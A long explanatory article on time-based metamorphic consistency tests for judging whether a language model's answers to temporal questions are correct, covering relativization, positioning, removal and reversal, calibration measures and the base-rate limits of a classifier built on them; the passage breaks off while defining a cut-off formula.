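# Using time-based consistency tests to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct

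## What does it mean to check an answer without knowing the truth?

Time-based consistency tests estimate whether a language model's answer to a factual question is correct, without a known correct answer to compare it with. They apply to temporal questions, whose answers depend on a stated or implied time. A program asks the model the question again after shifting the year, deleting it, or replacing it with a phrase like "20 years ago", then checks whether the new answer is consistent with the original. An answer is correct if it agrees with the ground truth, which is the answer recorded by a trusted source.

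In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It correctly answered Nawaz Sharif. It gave the same answer when they changed the year to 1995, 2010 and 1970. But Benazir Bhutto held the office in 1995, Yusuf Raza Gilani held it in 2010, and the post was vacant from 1958 to 1971.

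You can be suspicious of these answers without a list of prime ministers, because they put one man in office at both ends of a forty-year stretch. It looks very much as if the year in the question has no effect on what the model produces. The extra questions exposed this fault in how the model handles the question, but the 1992 answer, which is the one the user wanted, is still right. Only an experiment can show how often a fault of this kind goes together with a wrong answer.

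### Why a live system has no answer key

Researchers who evaluate a model before release use an answer key, a dataset that pairs every question with its correct answer. A deployed system has no answer key, because if it already had the correct answer, it would return that instead of asking the model. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) note in *Metamorphic Testing* that people don't normally verify the outputs of ordinary software in production either, because the volume of data is so large. Language models are even harder to check, since many prompts have several acceptable answers. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, that labeling by hand can't keep up with the number and variety of inputs.

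Answer keys for temporal questions also go out of date. The answer to "Who is the prime minister of Pakistan?" was Imran Khan in January 2022 and Shehbaz Sharif by that May. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of temporal question answering, reports that most datasets are static snapshots and that the few with regular updates often take a lot of work to maintain. A question may also leave its date implicit. One of the survey's examples asks who was prime minister of the UK when the Berlin Wall fell, so a key organized by year would help only after someone had worked out the year.

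An estimate of correctness is useful only if the system acts on it. The system can warn the user, decline to answer, or look the matter up before replying, and each action calls for a different amount of certainty. Mild suspicion is enough to justify a lookup, which takes only a little time and money. Declining requires stronger suspicion because it withholds every right answer that the test wrongly flags. In the Pakistan case, it would have withheld the correct answer for 1992, Nawaz Sharif.

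### Testing the relation between answers

Software engineers faced the problem of checking outputs without knowing the right answers long before language models existed. A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct, and the lack of a practical one is called the oracle problem. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a program that computes sines. Suppose the program returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Most people can't tell by looking whether that's right. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a tester can also run the program on π − 12 and compare the two outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the tester knows the program has a bug without knowing the true value of either sine.

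Chen and colleagues introduced this technique in 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. It needs a metamorphic relation, which consists of a rule for turning one input into another and a condition that the outputs must satisfy if the program is correct. One of their examples closely resembles the Pakistan case. A program looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list, but a bug makes it skip an element when it splits the list. The program still returns the right position for the first number the tester tries, but searching for that number's neighbors in the list exposes the bug.

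Passing a test is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than failing is that something is wrong. A sine routine that returned 0 for every input would satisfy sin(x) = sin(π − x). Similarly, a model that names Nawaz Sharif whatever the year will pass any test that only requires its answer to stay the same. So the kind of relation a test relies on matters a lot.

The simplest kind of test checks invariance, meaning that the answer should stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built such tests for systems that label text as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline shouldn't change the label, but it did in 20.8% of their test cases for Google's commercial service. With a temporal question, the irrelevant change might be moving "in 1992" from the end of the sentence to the beginning.

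In other tests, the answer should change in a known direction. Ribeiro and colleagues call these directional expectation tests. They added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets and checked that the sentiment score did not go up. With Google's service, the score went up in 34.6% of cases. Neither kind of test needs labeled data, because both only compare the system's outputs with each other.

Expected change is harder to apply to dates than to insults, because whether the answer should change depends on facts the tester doesn't have. Changing the year in the Pakistan question from 1992 to 1995 should produce a different name. Changing it to 1991, 1998 or 2014 should not, because Sharif was already in office in 1991 and had returned by 1998 and again by 2014.

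Another kind of check uses entailment, where one answer constrains another without having to equal it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 50% chance of Argentina winning the 2026 World Cup. The model must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win without surviving it. Temporal checks apply entailment to dates. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that the physicist Yoichiro Nambu received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2008, but when then asked when he received it, replies that he never did.

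Fluri and colleagues put all of these into one formula. Let f be the model and x₁, x₂, … the inputs. Suppose that whenever the inputs stand in some relation P, the true answers must stand in some relation Q. Then the model is consistent if

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

For invariance, P is "these questions mean the same" and Q is "these answers are the same". If the questions mean the same but the answers differ, at least one answer is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. In the Nambu case, the second answer is wrong (he did win in 2008), so a system that discarded the first because the two conflicted would lose a correct answer.

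That proof also depends on the rule having no exceptions. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that always hold, and accept that they will miss some errors as a result. Rules about dates in ordinary questions are often less strict than the rules of chess or probability. When a rule has exceptions, a violation is evidence of an error but not proof.

### From blind spots to a test suite

The temporal tests grew out of an earlier study of how models go wrong about time. In *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024) altered the year in questions that mentioned one. Rewriting the year as a relative expression ("3 years ago") cut performance by 23 to 35% for the two models they examined most closely, Alpaca-7B and OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Replacing it with a random year between 1900 and 2021 cut performance by 40% for Alpaca-7B and 53% for text-davinci-003.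 The models therefore kept roughly half of their performance when the year was random. Some of that is reasonable, since a detailed question about a minor news event may have only one possible answer whatever year it mentions.

They sorted the errors into four types:

- Temporal shift is an answer that belongs to a neighboring time, such as naming *Forrest Gump*, which won its Oscars in 1995, for the 1994 ceremony.
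- Time invariance is the same answer for every year. RedPajama-7B had Cristiano Ronaldo playing for Real Madrid throughout.
- Temporal inertia is an old fact that hangs on after a recent change, such as placing Tom Brady at the New England Patriots in 2020, the year he joined Tampa Bay.
- Referencing errors come from getting the current time wrong, so that "162 years ago" fails where "1859" works.

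Mistral-7B's answers about Pakistan are an example of time invariance, where a model gives the same answer regardless of the year. This was common on facts from 2010 to 2020. The share of relations with time-invariant answers was 21.4% for Alpaca-7B, 62.5% for text-davinci-003 and 66.9% for RedPajama-7B. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 is much larger than Alpaca-7B and was more accurate overall, but its rate of time invariance was about three times as high.

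To measure shifts and inertia, the 2024 study needed a dataset with correct answers for neighboring years. The 2025 paper widened the set of tests to eight, and for some of them it dropped the answer key. The eight temporal robustness tests are these:

- Relativization replaces the year with a relative expression: "What prize did Hemingway win in 1954?" becomes "What prize did Hemingway win 69 years ago?"
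- Removal deletes the time reference: "What prize did Hemingway win?"
- Positioning moves the time reference to the front: "In 1954, what prize did Hemingway win?"
- Year shift changes the year by a set amount, for instance to 1953, 1949 or 1944.
- Reversal asks when the answer held: "When did Yoichiro Nambu receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?"
- Fact checking presents a dated claim, such as a new Sri Lankan levy on people leaving the country in 2023, and asks for a verdict of true, false or conflicting.
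- Event dating describes an event and asks for its year, month or exact date.
- Event ordering names two events, such as Albania and Croatia joining NATO and Ecuador declaring independence from Spain, and asks which came first.

Wallat and colleagues used four of these tests without an answer key: relativization, removal, positioning and reversal. These are query-only tests, meaning a program can build them from the user's question and the model's answer. Year shift has the Sharif problem, because nobody can tell whether the answer should change without knowing who held office when. Fact checking, dating and ordering start from a claim or an event, which a user asking a question hasn't supplied.

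Both studies tested models that are now old. The 2025 paper covered six, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, and its error rates should not be taken as estimates for current systems. But the weakness remains. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (August 2026) compared the year a model gives as the present when asked directly with the year implied by the verb tense it favors. Putting a different year in the prompt changed the directly stated year in 94.6% of cases and the year implied by tense in 1.7%. This is a particular problem for relativization, because "20 years ago" doesn't identify a year until the present is fixed. *Temporal Referential Consistency* (2025), a benchmark in English, French and Romanian, also found models insufficiently consistent across different ways of referring to time.

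### How to tell whether a test works

Each test gives an answer a consistency score from 0 to 1, which measures how well the model's answer to the changed question fits its original answer. To find out whether these scores predict correctness, researchers use questions with known answers and compare the scores with whether the model answered correctly.

The base rate is the share of all the model's answers that are correct. Llama 3.1 8B answered 26.3% of the 2025 paper's news questions correctly in their original form. A test that called every one of its answers wrong would therefore be right 73.7% of the time, yet it would be useless. A test's accuracy has to be higher than what it would get by giving every answer the same verdict.

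AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this by depending only on how the scores rank the answers. It is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible correct-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair counts as half, which matters when a test can only pass or fail.

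A system is well calibrated if its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. If it gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8 and 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, there is a gap of 0.2. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If the system that got 60 right also gives another 100 answers a confidence of 0.3, and 30 of those are right, the second group's gap is 0 and the ECE over all 200 answers is 0.1.

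Scores can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If every Llama answer gets the score 0.263, calibration is perfect over the whole set, but AUROC is 0.5 because the score never distinguishes one answer from another. If scores rank every correct answer above every wrong one, dividing them all by ten leaves AUROC at 1 but makes them meaningless as probabilities. A ranking is enough for a system that looks up the least reliable tenth of its answers, but a system that tells users an answer is "80% likely to be correct" also needs calibration.

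### One answer or a whole model

Wallat and colleagues propose two uses for their tests. Developers can run them before release, alongside the usual accuracy measurements, to see how robustly a model handles time. A system can also run them when it answers a question, to help the user decide whether to trust that particular answer. A test that works well for the first use may be useless for the second.

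The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays at a superhuman level, as anyone can confirm by letting it play games, but its overall record doesn't show which positions it evaluates inconsistently. Fluri and colleagues tested it on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, along with rotated and mirrored copies that are equivalent under the rules. In 0.09% of cases, or about 180 positions, its evaluations of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

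Pooling answers from different models can make a consistency test seem better at judging single answers than it is. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and passes the test 95% of the time, while model B answers 40% correctly and passes 70% of the time. The test ranks the two models correctly. But suppose also that each model's pass rate is the same for its right and wrong answers. A pass then carries no information about whether a given answer from either model is correct, and the AUROC within each model is exactly 0.5. If we pool 100 answers from each model, the AUROC rises to about 0.55, purely because A is more accurate and more likely to pass. Anyone who wants to know whether a test can judge single answers should therefore look at each model's results separately.

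## How does each test work, and what should a correct answer do?

All four query-only tests involve rewriting the question and comparing the model's new answer with its original one. The tests differ in what the new answer should be and in why a correct original answer might still fail.

Wallat and colleagues use the example of which team Bernardo Corradi, an Italian footballer, played for in 2006. Corradi began that year at Parma, on loan from the Spanish club Valencia, and Manchester City bought him on July 20. "Parma" and "Manchester City" are therefore both correct answers. "Valencia" is arguable, because the club held his contract until July but he wasn't playing there.

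The table shows the question in its original form and after each rewrite. The reversed version assumes that the model first answered "Manchester City".

| Version | Question | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Which team did Bernardo Corradi play for in 2006? | Parma or Manchester City |
| Relativization | Which team did Bernardo Corradi play for 17 years ago? | Parma or Manchester City, if the present year is 2023 |
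| Positioning | In 2006, which team did Bernardo Corradi play for? | Parma or Manchester City |
| Removal | Which team did Bernardo Corradi play for? | Any of his 14 senior clubs |
| Reversal | When did Bernardo Corradi play for Manchester City? | A period that includes part of 2006 |

Suppose the model answers "Manchester City" to the original question and "Parma" when the year comes first. Both answers are right, because a footballer who changes clubs in July has two teams for that year, but the model still fails the test. The rule that questions with the same meaning should get the same answer always holds only when there is one correct answer, as with the sine of 12.

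Elections and marriages produce years like this too. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, call a date transitional if it falls only partly within the period when a fact held, as 2006 does for Corradi at both clubs. The researchers could leave transitional dates out of their comparisons because they had the start and end date of every fact. A live system doesn't have those dates, so some of its mismatches will be pairs of true answers.

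### Deciding whether two answers match

Models reply in free text, so the program needs a rule for deciding whether two replies name the same thing. Exact comparison is too strict, since it treats "Manchester City" and "Manchester City F.C." as different clubs. A common alternative is word overlap. Let P be the share of words in the new answer that also appear in the original one, and R the share of words in the original that also appear in the new one. The F1 score combines them:

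F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For "Manchester City F.C." against "Manchester City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, which seems reasonable. But "Man City" and "Manchester United" both score 0.5 against "Manchester City", so no cut-off can accept the nickname and reject the rival club.

The program could instead check whether one reply contains the other. This works for long replies, but if the model answers the undated question by listing Corradi's clubs, that list will match almost anything the model said about 2006. A second language model can judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but this requires an extra call, and the second model can make mistakes. The program also needs a rule for refusals, because two replies of "I don't know" match without giving the user an answer.

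Wallat and colleagues don't say how they matched answers when they computed their consistency scores, which makes the scores hard to reproduce. For example, "Manchester United" could earn half a point for a partial match under word overlap but nothing under exact comparison.

### Relativization depends on the year the model assumes

To relativize the question, a program subtracts 2006 from the current year and replaces the date with the result. The answer should stay the same, since both expressions refer to the same year. This holds only if the program and the model use the same current year.

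A model that assumes the year is 2023 would interpret "17 years ago" as 2006, but one that assumes it is 2026 would get 2009, the year Corradi left Reggina for Udinese. Conversely, a program run in 2026 would write 2006 as "20 years ago", and a model that still assumes it is 2023 would get 2003 and answer "Lazio". The test would record an inconsistency, even though Corradi did play for Lazio in 2003 and the model subtracted correctly.

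In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current year in ten different wordings. They also gave models fragments such as "In 1960 there", with different years. They took the year implied by a model's grammar to be the first one for which a past-tense verb was less likely to come next than a present or future one.

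Across 13 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the year estimated from grammar was about ten months from the end of the training data on average. Direct questions worked badly on base models. Two sizes of OLMo2, an open model with data up to December 2023, gave years that averaged between 2011 and 2016. After instruction training, both sizes answered 2023 for every wording of the question.

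So OLMo2 would probably read "17 years ago" as 2006 even today, if nothing in the prompt mentioned the date. But neither method uses a phrase like "17 years ago", so it is unclear whether a model counts back from the year it states or from the year its grammar implies. The difference matters when a prompt supplies a new date, because usually only the stated year changes to match.

Prompts supply a date more often than users realize. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, report that the default prompt formats of Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS insert the current date automatically, while Qwen3's doesn't. But when they accessed Qwen3 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, it gave the date as July 10, 2026, even though they had left the system prompt (text that a developer or provider places before the user's message) empty. The provider had evidently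 added the date. The same model can therefore interpret "17 years ago" as different years depending on how a program accesses it.

This may have affected the 2025 results. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the six models Wallat and colleagues tested, came out in July 2024. If they ran it with its default format, the prompt contained a date no earlier than 2024, so "17 years ago" no longer meant 2006.

Hidden dates can disturb the other tests too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked nine models questions unrelated to time, changing only the date in the system prompt to each day of 2024. On multiple-choice questions, the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst day averaged 2.5 percentage points and reached 6. No date was good for models in general. A given date moved two models' accuracy in the same direction only 51% of the time, which is what chance would produce. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.1,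 which they tested over one week in December 2025, varied by up to 4 points.

The answers that changed with the date were mostly ones to which the model assigned a low probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the chosen option was 42% where the choice varied with the date and 84% where it didn't. Repeated runs with the same date gave identical results. A program should therefore write the same date into the prompt for both versions of a question. Otherwise it may record a mismatch only because it sent one version before midnight and the other after.

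Relativization tests subtraction as well as knowledge of football. A simple control is to ask the model separately which year was 17 years ago. If it answers "2006" but still names a different club, its assumed current date and its arithmetic are unlikely to have caused the inconsistency.

Wallat and colleagues didn't run this control, but they checked the answers to the rewritten questions against the ground truth. After relativization, the six models gave wrong answers to between 28 and 50% of the questions they had first answered correctly. A test that flags mismatches would have cast doubt on those correct first answers, so a single failed relativization is weak grounds for withholding an answer.

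### Positioning keeps the meaning and moves the year

Positioning is the simplest of the four tests because it requires no arithmetic and no assumption about the current date. The program moves a time phrase, such as "in 2006", to the front of the question, and the answer should stay the same.

The rewrite can still change a question's meaning if the question mentions more than one event. In "Which player who joined Manchester City in 2006 scored twice against Fulham?", the year refers to the transfer. In "In 2006, which player who joined Manchester City scored twice against Fulham?", it more naturally refers to the goals. Corradi did both in 2006, so both questions have the same answer, but they would not if he had joined in one year and scored in the next. A program that moves the phrase without parsing the sentence won't detect this change in meaning.

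Putting the year first produced a net gain of 1 to 5% in correct answers. A net gain of four answers could mean that the model gained four and lost none, or that it gained fourteen and lost ten. The second case would produce many more mismatches. The gain suggests that when the two versions disagree and only one is right, the version with the year first is right more often.

Wallat and colleagues offer only an untested hypothesis about why the order matters. One plausible explanation is that these models process text from left to right, so at each word they can use earlier words but not later ones. A model can therefore use "2006" when it processes "Bernardo Corradi" only if the year comes first. Putting the year first could also help because the order is familiar, since encyclopedias and news reports often open a sentence with the year.

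Research on model internals gives the first explanation some indirect support. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) searched three small models for the parts that handle years. They used transcoders, which imitate one component of each layer with a much larger set of simpler units. These units, called features, are easier to interpret.

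In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, researchers found 31 features that were active whatever year the question mentioned. Suppressing these features lowered F1 scores on questions about 2020 from 0.91 to 0.38 and shifted the model toward the answers it would give to a question about the most recent case. Suppressing 31 random features lowered the scores only to 0.74. The model seems to use the year to filter what it recalls.

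Govindan and colleagues saw a similar shift when the year came at the end of the question, so the filter operates in both positions. Explaining the gain from positioning would require showing that the filter works better when the year comes first, and their experiments don't compare the two positions.

### Removal can mean opposite things

Removal deletes only "in 2006" from the question. Unlike relativization and positioning, this changes the question's meaning, so Wallat and colleagues expected performance to fall. It fell by 40 to 49% across the six models.

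That loss comes from scoring the answer to the undated question against the correct answer to the dated one, so it isn't an error rate. "Lazio" is a correct reply to "Which team did Bernardo Corradi play for?", but it counts as a loss because the dated question is about 2006, when he wasn't at Lazio. Similarly, Ernest Hemingway won the Pulitzer Prize in 1953 and the Nobel Prize in 1954, so a model that answers "the Pulitzer" when the year is removed from the question has made no mistake.

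Perhaps more surprisingly, at least half of the correct answers survived in every model, much as in the 2024 study with random years. This may be because the question has only one possible answer or because the model is ignoring the year.

This is why agreement on the removal test is hard to interpret. A model that names Paris as the capital of France in 1995, and names Paris again when the year is removed, is right both times. But Mistral-7B, which named Nawaz Sharif for every year in the Pakistan example, would very likely name him with no year given, so its answers would agree too. Disagreement is just as ambiguous, because the model may have been using the year, as it should, or guessing both times.

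Whether agreement is reassuring or suspicious therefore depends on whether the fact changes over time. A program could roughly guess this from the type of question, since people change teams and offices but not birthplaces. It would then at least avoid treating an unchanged answer about a footballer's club the same way as one about his birthplace.

Deleting the year also leaves the verb tense unchanged, so "Who was prime minister of Pakistan?" still refers to the past and "Who is prime minister?" to the present. With only the tense to indicate the date, a model may name whoever holds the post now, or held it when its training data ended.

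The largest loss under relativization, 50%, is at least as bad as the largest under removal, 49%, so at least one of the six models did no better with a relative date than with no date. A model that works out a relative date incorrectly can do worse than it would with no date, because it then relies on a specific wrong year.

### Reversal asks when the answer was true

Reversal builds a new question out of the model's first answer. If the model named Manchester City for 2006, the program asks when Corradi played for Manchester City. It shouldn't expect the same answer back, because the first reply was a club and the second should be a date. Let y be the year in the original question, and let a and b be the first and last years of the period the model now gives. The answers are consistent if

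a ≤ y ≤ b.

"2006 to 2008" passes. To apply the rule, the program must extract a and b from phrases such as "the 2006–07 season" or "from July 2006 until his release two years later".

The test works best when the model has given a fact from the wrong time. Suppose its first answer for 2006 was "Lazio". If the model correctly dates Corradi's spell there to 2002–2004, the reversed question exposes the error. The positioning test would miss it if the model repeated "Lazio" when the question put the year first. The program should ask the reversed question in a new conversation, because if the earlier answer is in the context, the model may give dates that fit it.

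Correct first answers can fail too. Corradi had two loan spells at Parma, in 2005–06 and 2007–08. A model that answers "Parma" for 2006 and then gives only the second spell fails the test, although both answers are true. A model that replies "2007" when asked about Manchester City also fails, although he was there in 2007. A vague reply, such as "During his career, from 1994 to 2012", can pass without showing any knowledge, because it includes 2006 whichever club the question names.

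Writing the reversed question is also harder than moving or deleting a phrase, and a program may need a language model to do it. Ammar Khodja and colleagues used GPT-4o for a similar job, turning 2,098 facts from a database into questions. GPT-4o failed outright on 53 facts, and 64 of the questions had the wrong part of the fact as their answer. Even after they removed these, 1 of the 50 questions they checked by hand was faulty.

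But the main difficulty is that a model may recall a fact in one direction and not in the other. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed this with fictitious celebrities. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the setup. GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and the training text presented each celebrity in only one order. Some appeared only with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others only with the description first. Models that had learned a fact in one order could not generalize to the other, so they couldn't name Barrington when asked who directed the film.

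*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the reversal curse for a general relation R, such as "directed", and its inverse R⁻¹, "was directed by". A model has the reversal curse if it handles a R b well but struggles with b R⁻¹ a.

The temporal reversal test only partly fits this pattern. Corradi's name stays in both questions, while the club and the year change places. Real texts about footballers also mention clubs and dates in either order, whereas the texts about the invented celebrities used only one order. Still, a model that can name Corradi's club when given 2006 may be unable to name the year when given Manchester City.

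The results for the six older models fit that worry. When the question was reversed, the models lost between 47 and 68% of their correct answers, the largest losses of the four tests. At a loss of 68%, a model that correctly named the event for a given year could give the year for that event only about a third of the time.

Newer models still have trouble with reversed questions in general. Search Engine Journal, in *Google: Subject/Object Entity Order Affects AI Answers*, reports on a Google study of models including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5. The models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them when answering directly. One cause was the order of subject and object. In the study's example, "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club", a model can name the club when given the band more easily than it can name the band when given the club.

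The same models could often recognize the answer to a reversed question in a multiple-choice list. Reasoning before answering cut the share of facts they failed to recall to 11 or 12%. A program might therefore reduce false alarms in the reversal test by letting the model reason first or by offering it several periods to choose from, although a list also makes it easier to pass by luck. Rephrasing a question without reversing it made little difference to recall, so the positioning test may flag few answers from models like these.

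### How reliably models match facts to dates

Wallat and colleagues also report results for year shift and event ordering at several distances. These should show whether models make more mistakes with a one-year change than with a ten-year change, and whether two events are harder to order when they are close together in time. But several of the columns are identical across distances. Separate measurements rarely agree so exactly, so an error in preparing the figures seems more likely than a real pattern, and these results deserve little weight.

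Ammar Khodja and colleagues provide better evidence on distance. Their dataset, TimeStress, contains 2,003 well-known facts that held for a limited period, with an average of 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates for each. One fact is that Gerald Ford was Betty Ford's husband from 1948 to 2006. The models don't have to generate an answer. Instead, the researchers measure how probable a model finds the known answer after a correct date and after an incorrect one. The model wins the comparison if

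Pr(answer | correct date) > Pr(answer | incorrect date).

They tested 18 models from the Mistral, OpenELM, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The five most robust models won between 72 and 83% of their comparisons, so the date clearly influences them. But the best model won every comparison for only 6% of the facts, and most of the others did so for at most 2%.

The 6% figure is low partly because each fact involves many comparisons, about 270 on average if every correct date is compared with every incorrect date of the same precision. A model that preferred the correct date with a probability of 99% in each comparison, independently of the rest, would do so in every comparison for only about 7% of facts. The win rates are more relevant to a consistency test with two or three extra questions, but even they imply that the models often prefer a wrong date.

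The wrong dates that models prefer are sometimes far from the true period. The researchers measure a date's distance as the number of days between it and the middle of the true period, divided by the length of that period. One of their incorrect statements places Samarkand in the Soviet Union in 1789, at a distance of about 2.4. For some facts, the correct date beat the wrong one in at least 95% of a model's comparisons, which suggests that the model knew those facts well. Among the wrong dates that still beat a correct one for these facts, 28% had a distance of at least 1, and 9% had a distance of at least 3. A person who knew when the Soviet Union existed would not make that kind of mistake, but these models sometimes do, even on facts they otherwise date correctly.

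A correct answer should also hold when the question states the time more or less precisely. If Gerald Ford was Betty Ford's husband throughout 1983, he was her husband in March 1983 and on March 21, 1983. The researchers took facts for which a model had a perfect record at one level of precision (year, month or day) and checked its record at the others. For the five most robust models, the perfect record did not carry over in 38% of cases. Adding an explanation of how years, months and days fit together reduced this only to 32%. Wallat and colleagues likewise found models especially sensitive to how precisely a question states the time. So a user who asks about a particular day may get a different answer from one who asks about the year, even when the fact held all year. Because TimeStress consists of popular facts, the researchers who built it expect models to do worse on facts in general.

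## How well do the four tests predict correctness?

One failed test is weak evidence against an answer because correct answers often fail too, but four tests together might predict correctness better. Wallat and colleagues tried this on 3,000 temporal questions with known answers. They recorded the model's original answer to each question, automatically rewrote the question for each of the four tests, and computed a consistency score for each test. They used these scores to predict whether the original answer was correct.

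Suppose the question about Corradi's club in 2006 scores 0 on relativization, 1 on positioning, 0 on removal and 1 on reversal. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, estimates whether that pattern is more typical of right or wrong answers. It can do better than a plain average of the scores by weighting each test separately. For example, it could give agreement after removal no weight, or even count it against an answer.

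For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions beat a majority classifier by 14.9% on a balanced test set. A majority classifier labels every answer with the more common verdict, so it scores 50% on a balanced set, where half the answers are right.

### What "14.9%" could mean

The text doesn't make clear whether the figure is a gain of 14.9 percentage points, which would put the accuracy at 64.9%, or a relative gain of 14.9%, which would put it at about 57.5% (50 × 1.149).

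Machine learning papers often write "%" when they mean percentage points, which favors 64.9%. But other percentages in the same paper are clearly relative. Removal reduced every model's accuracy by at least 40%, and Llama 3.1 8B answered only 26.3% of the news questions correctly before removal, so its accuracy could not have fallen by 40 points. The calculations therefore need to be done with both 64.9% and the figure that a relative reading gives.

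The researchers don't report AUROC, but either figure roughly indicates it. If the classifier outputs only "correct" or "wrong", its AUROC equals its accuracy on a balanced set, so it would be 0.649 or 0.575. If the classifier also produces a graded score, that score may rank answers somewhat better than the verdicts do.

The March 2025 preprint omits the type of classifier, the weight of each test, the source of the 3,000 questions, and how they were split between fitting and testing. The source matters because Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 7.3% of the questions used for the reversal test, which came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. If the 3,000 questions mix news and Wikidata, a classifier could gain accuracy just by detecting which source a question came from, much as pooling two models can inflate the AUROC.

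How far to trust the result depends partly on the size of the test set. If Llama answered 26.3% of the 3,000 questions correctly, a balanced set could hold at most 789 right answers and 789 wrong ones, and some of those would be used to fit the classifier. If 300 answers were left for testing, the 95% margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points either way. An accuracy of 64.9% would then be well above the 50% expected from guessing, but 57.5% would be only just above it. The researchers also ran each experiment only once, so we don't know how much the result varies between runs.

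They report this result only for Llama 3.1 8B, although they tested six models. They also don't say how much each test contributes to the result, so one of the four could account for nearly all of it.

A more serious gap is that the four tests were not compared with asking the identical question four more times. Repeating the question would take the same number of extra calls to the model, and an answer that keeps changing is suspicious even when the year in the question stays the same. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the 14.9% comes from testing the model's handling of time and how much from asking it more often.

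### What the verdict is worth in real use

In practice, correct and wrong answers aren't equally common. On the news questions, 73.7% of Llama's answers were wrong, so a classifier that accepts even a modest share of wrong answers will accept many of them.

The table shows the results for 1,000 answers at that base rate if the classifier makes errors equally often on right and wrong answers. An accuracy of 64.9% then means that it accepts 64.9% of the right answers and 35.1% of the wrong ones.

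| Step | If accuracy is 64.9% | If accuracy is 57.45% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers marked "correct" | 263 × 0.649 = 171 | 263 × 0.5745 = 151 |
| Wrong answers marked "correct" | 737 × 0.351 = 259 | 737 × 0.4255 = 314 |
| All answers marked "correct" | 171 + 259 = 430 | 151 + 314 = 465 |
| Share of these that are right | 171 / 430 ≈ 40% | 151 / 465 ≈ 33% |

So an answer marked "correct" is still more likely to be wrong than right, although it is right more often than the 26.3% rate for all answers. The "wrong" label is more reliable, since 84% or 79% of the answers that carry it are wrong. But 73.7% of all answers are wrong, so the tests improve on that rate by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

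On this mix, the classifier is 64.9% accurate, which is lower than the 73.7% you'd get by calling every answer wrong. It is still useful for sorting, because 40% of the answers it marks "correct" are right, compared with 16% of those it marks "wrong".

The chance that an answer marked "correct" is right depends heavily on how often the model is right overall. Llama answered only 7.3% of the Wikidata questions correctly, so with the same error rates, an answer marked "correct" would be right 13% or 10% of the time. GPT-4 answered 43.3% of the news questions correctly, so with the same error rates, the figure would be 59% or 51%. The GPT-4 figures are hypothetical, because nobody has reported how well the tests separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

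The assumption of equal error rates matters too. A classifier could reach 64.9% on a balanced set by accepting 90% of right answers and rejecting 39.8% of wrong ones. In use, it would mark 680 of the 1,000 answers "correct", and 35% of those would be right. If it instead accepted 39.8% of right answers and rejected 90% of wrong ones, it would mark only 178 answers "correct", but 59% of those would be right. A developer can often move between these behaviors by changing the score an answer needs to pass.

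### The labels the method still needs

The system works "without ground truth" only once it is running, when it computes the four scores without knowing the true answer. But training a classifier requires answers that someone has already labeled right or wrong, and measuring its accuracy requires more of them.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, make the same division for a different kind of checker. They trained a component called a selector to judge whether an answer from Qwen3-14B was correct. They used 2,000 labeled questions to train it, 500 to turn its scores into probabilities, and 2,500 to test it. Neither the model nor the selector received the known answers as input.

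A developer using the temporal tests would need something similar, and would have to recheck the classifier after changing the model. The labels can also be wrong. Terven and colleagues note that exact matching rejects a valid answer if the key doesn't list it. If the key listed only Parma for Corradi in 2006, exact matching would mark "Manchester City" as an error, and the classifier would be trained on that wrong label.

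### Choosing a cut-off

If the classifier gives each answer a graded score, the developer has to choose the lowest score at which the system will show an answer. Let N be the number of questions, and let C and E be the numbers of correct and wrong answers the system shows. Two quantities describe the result:

share answered = (C + E) / N

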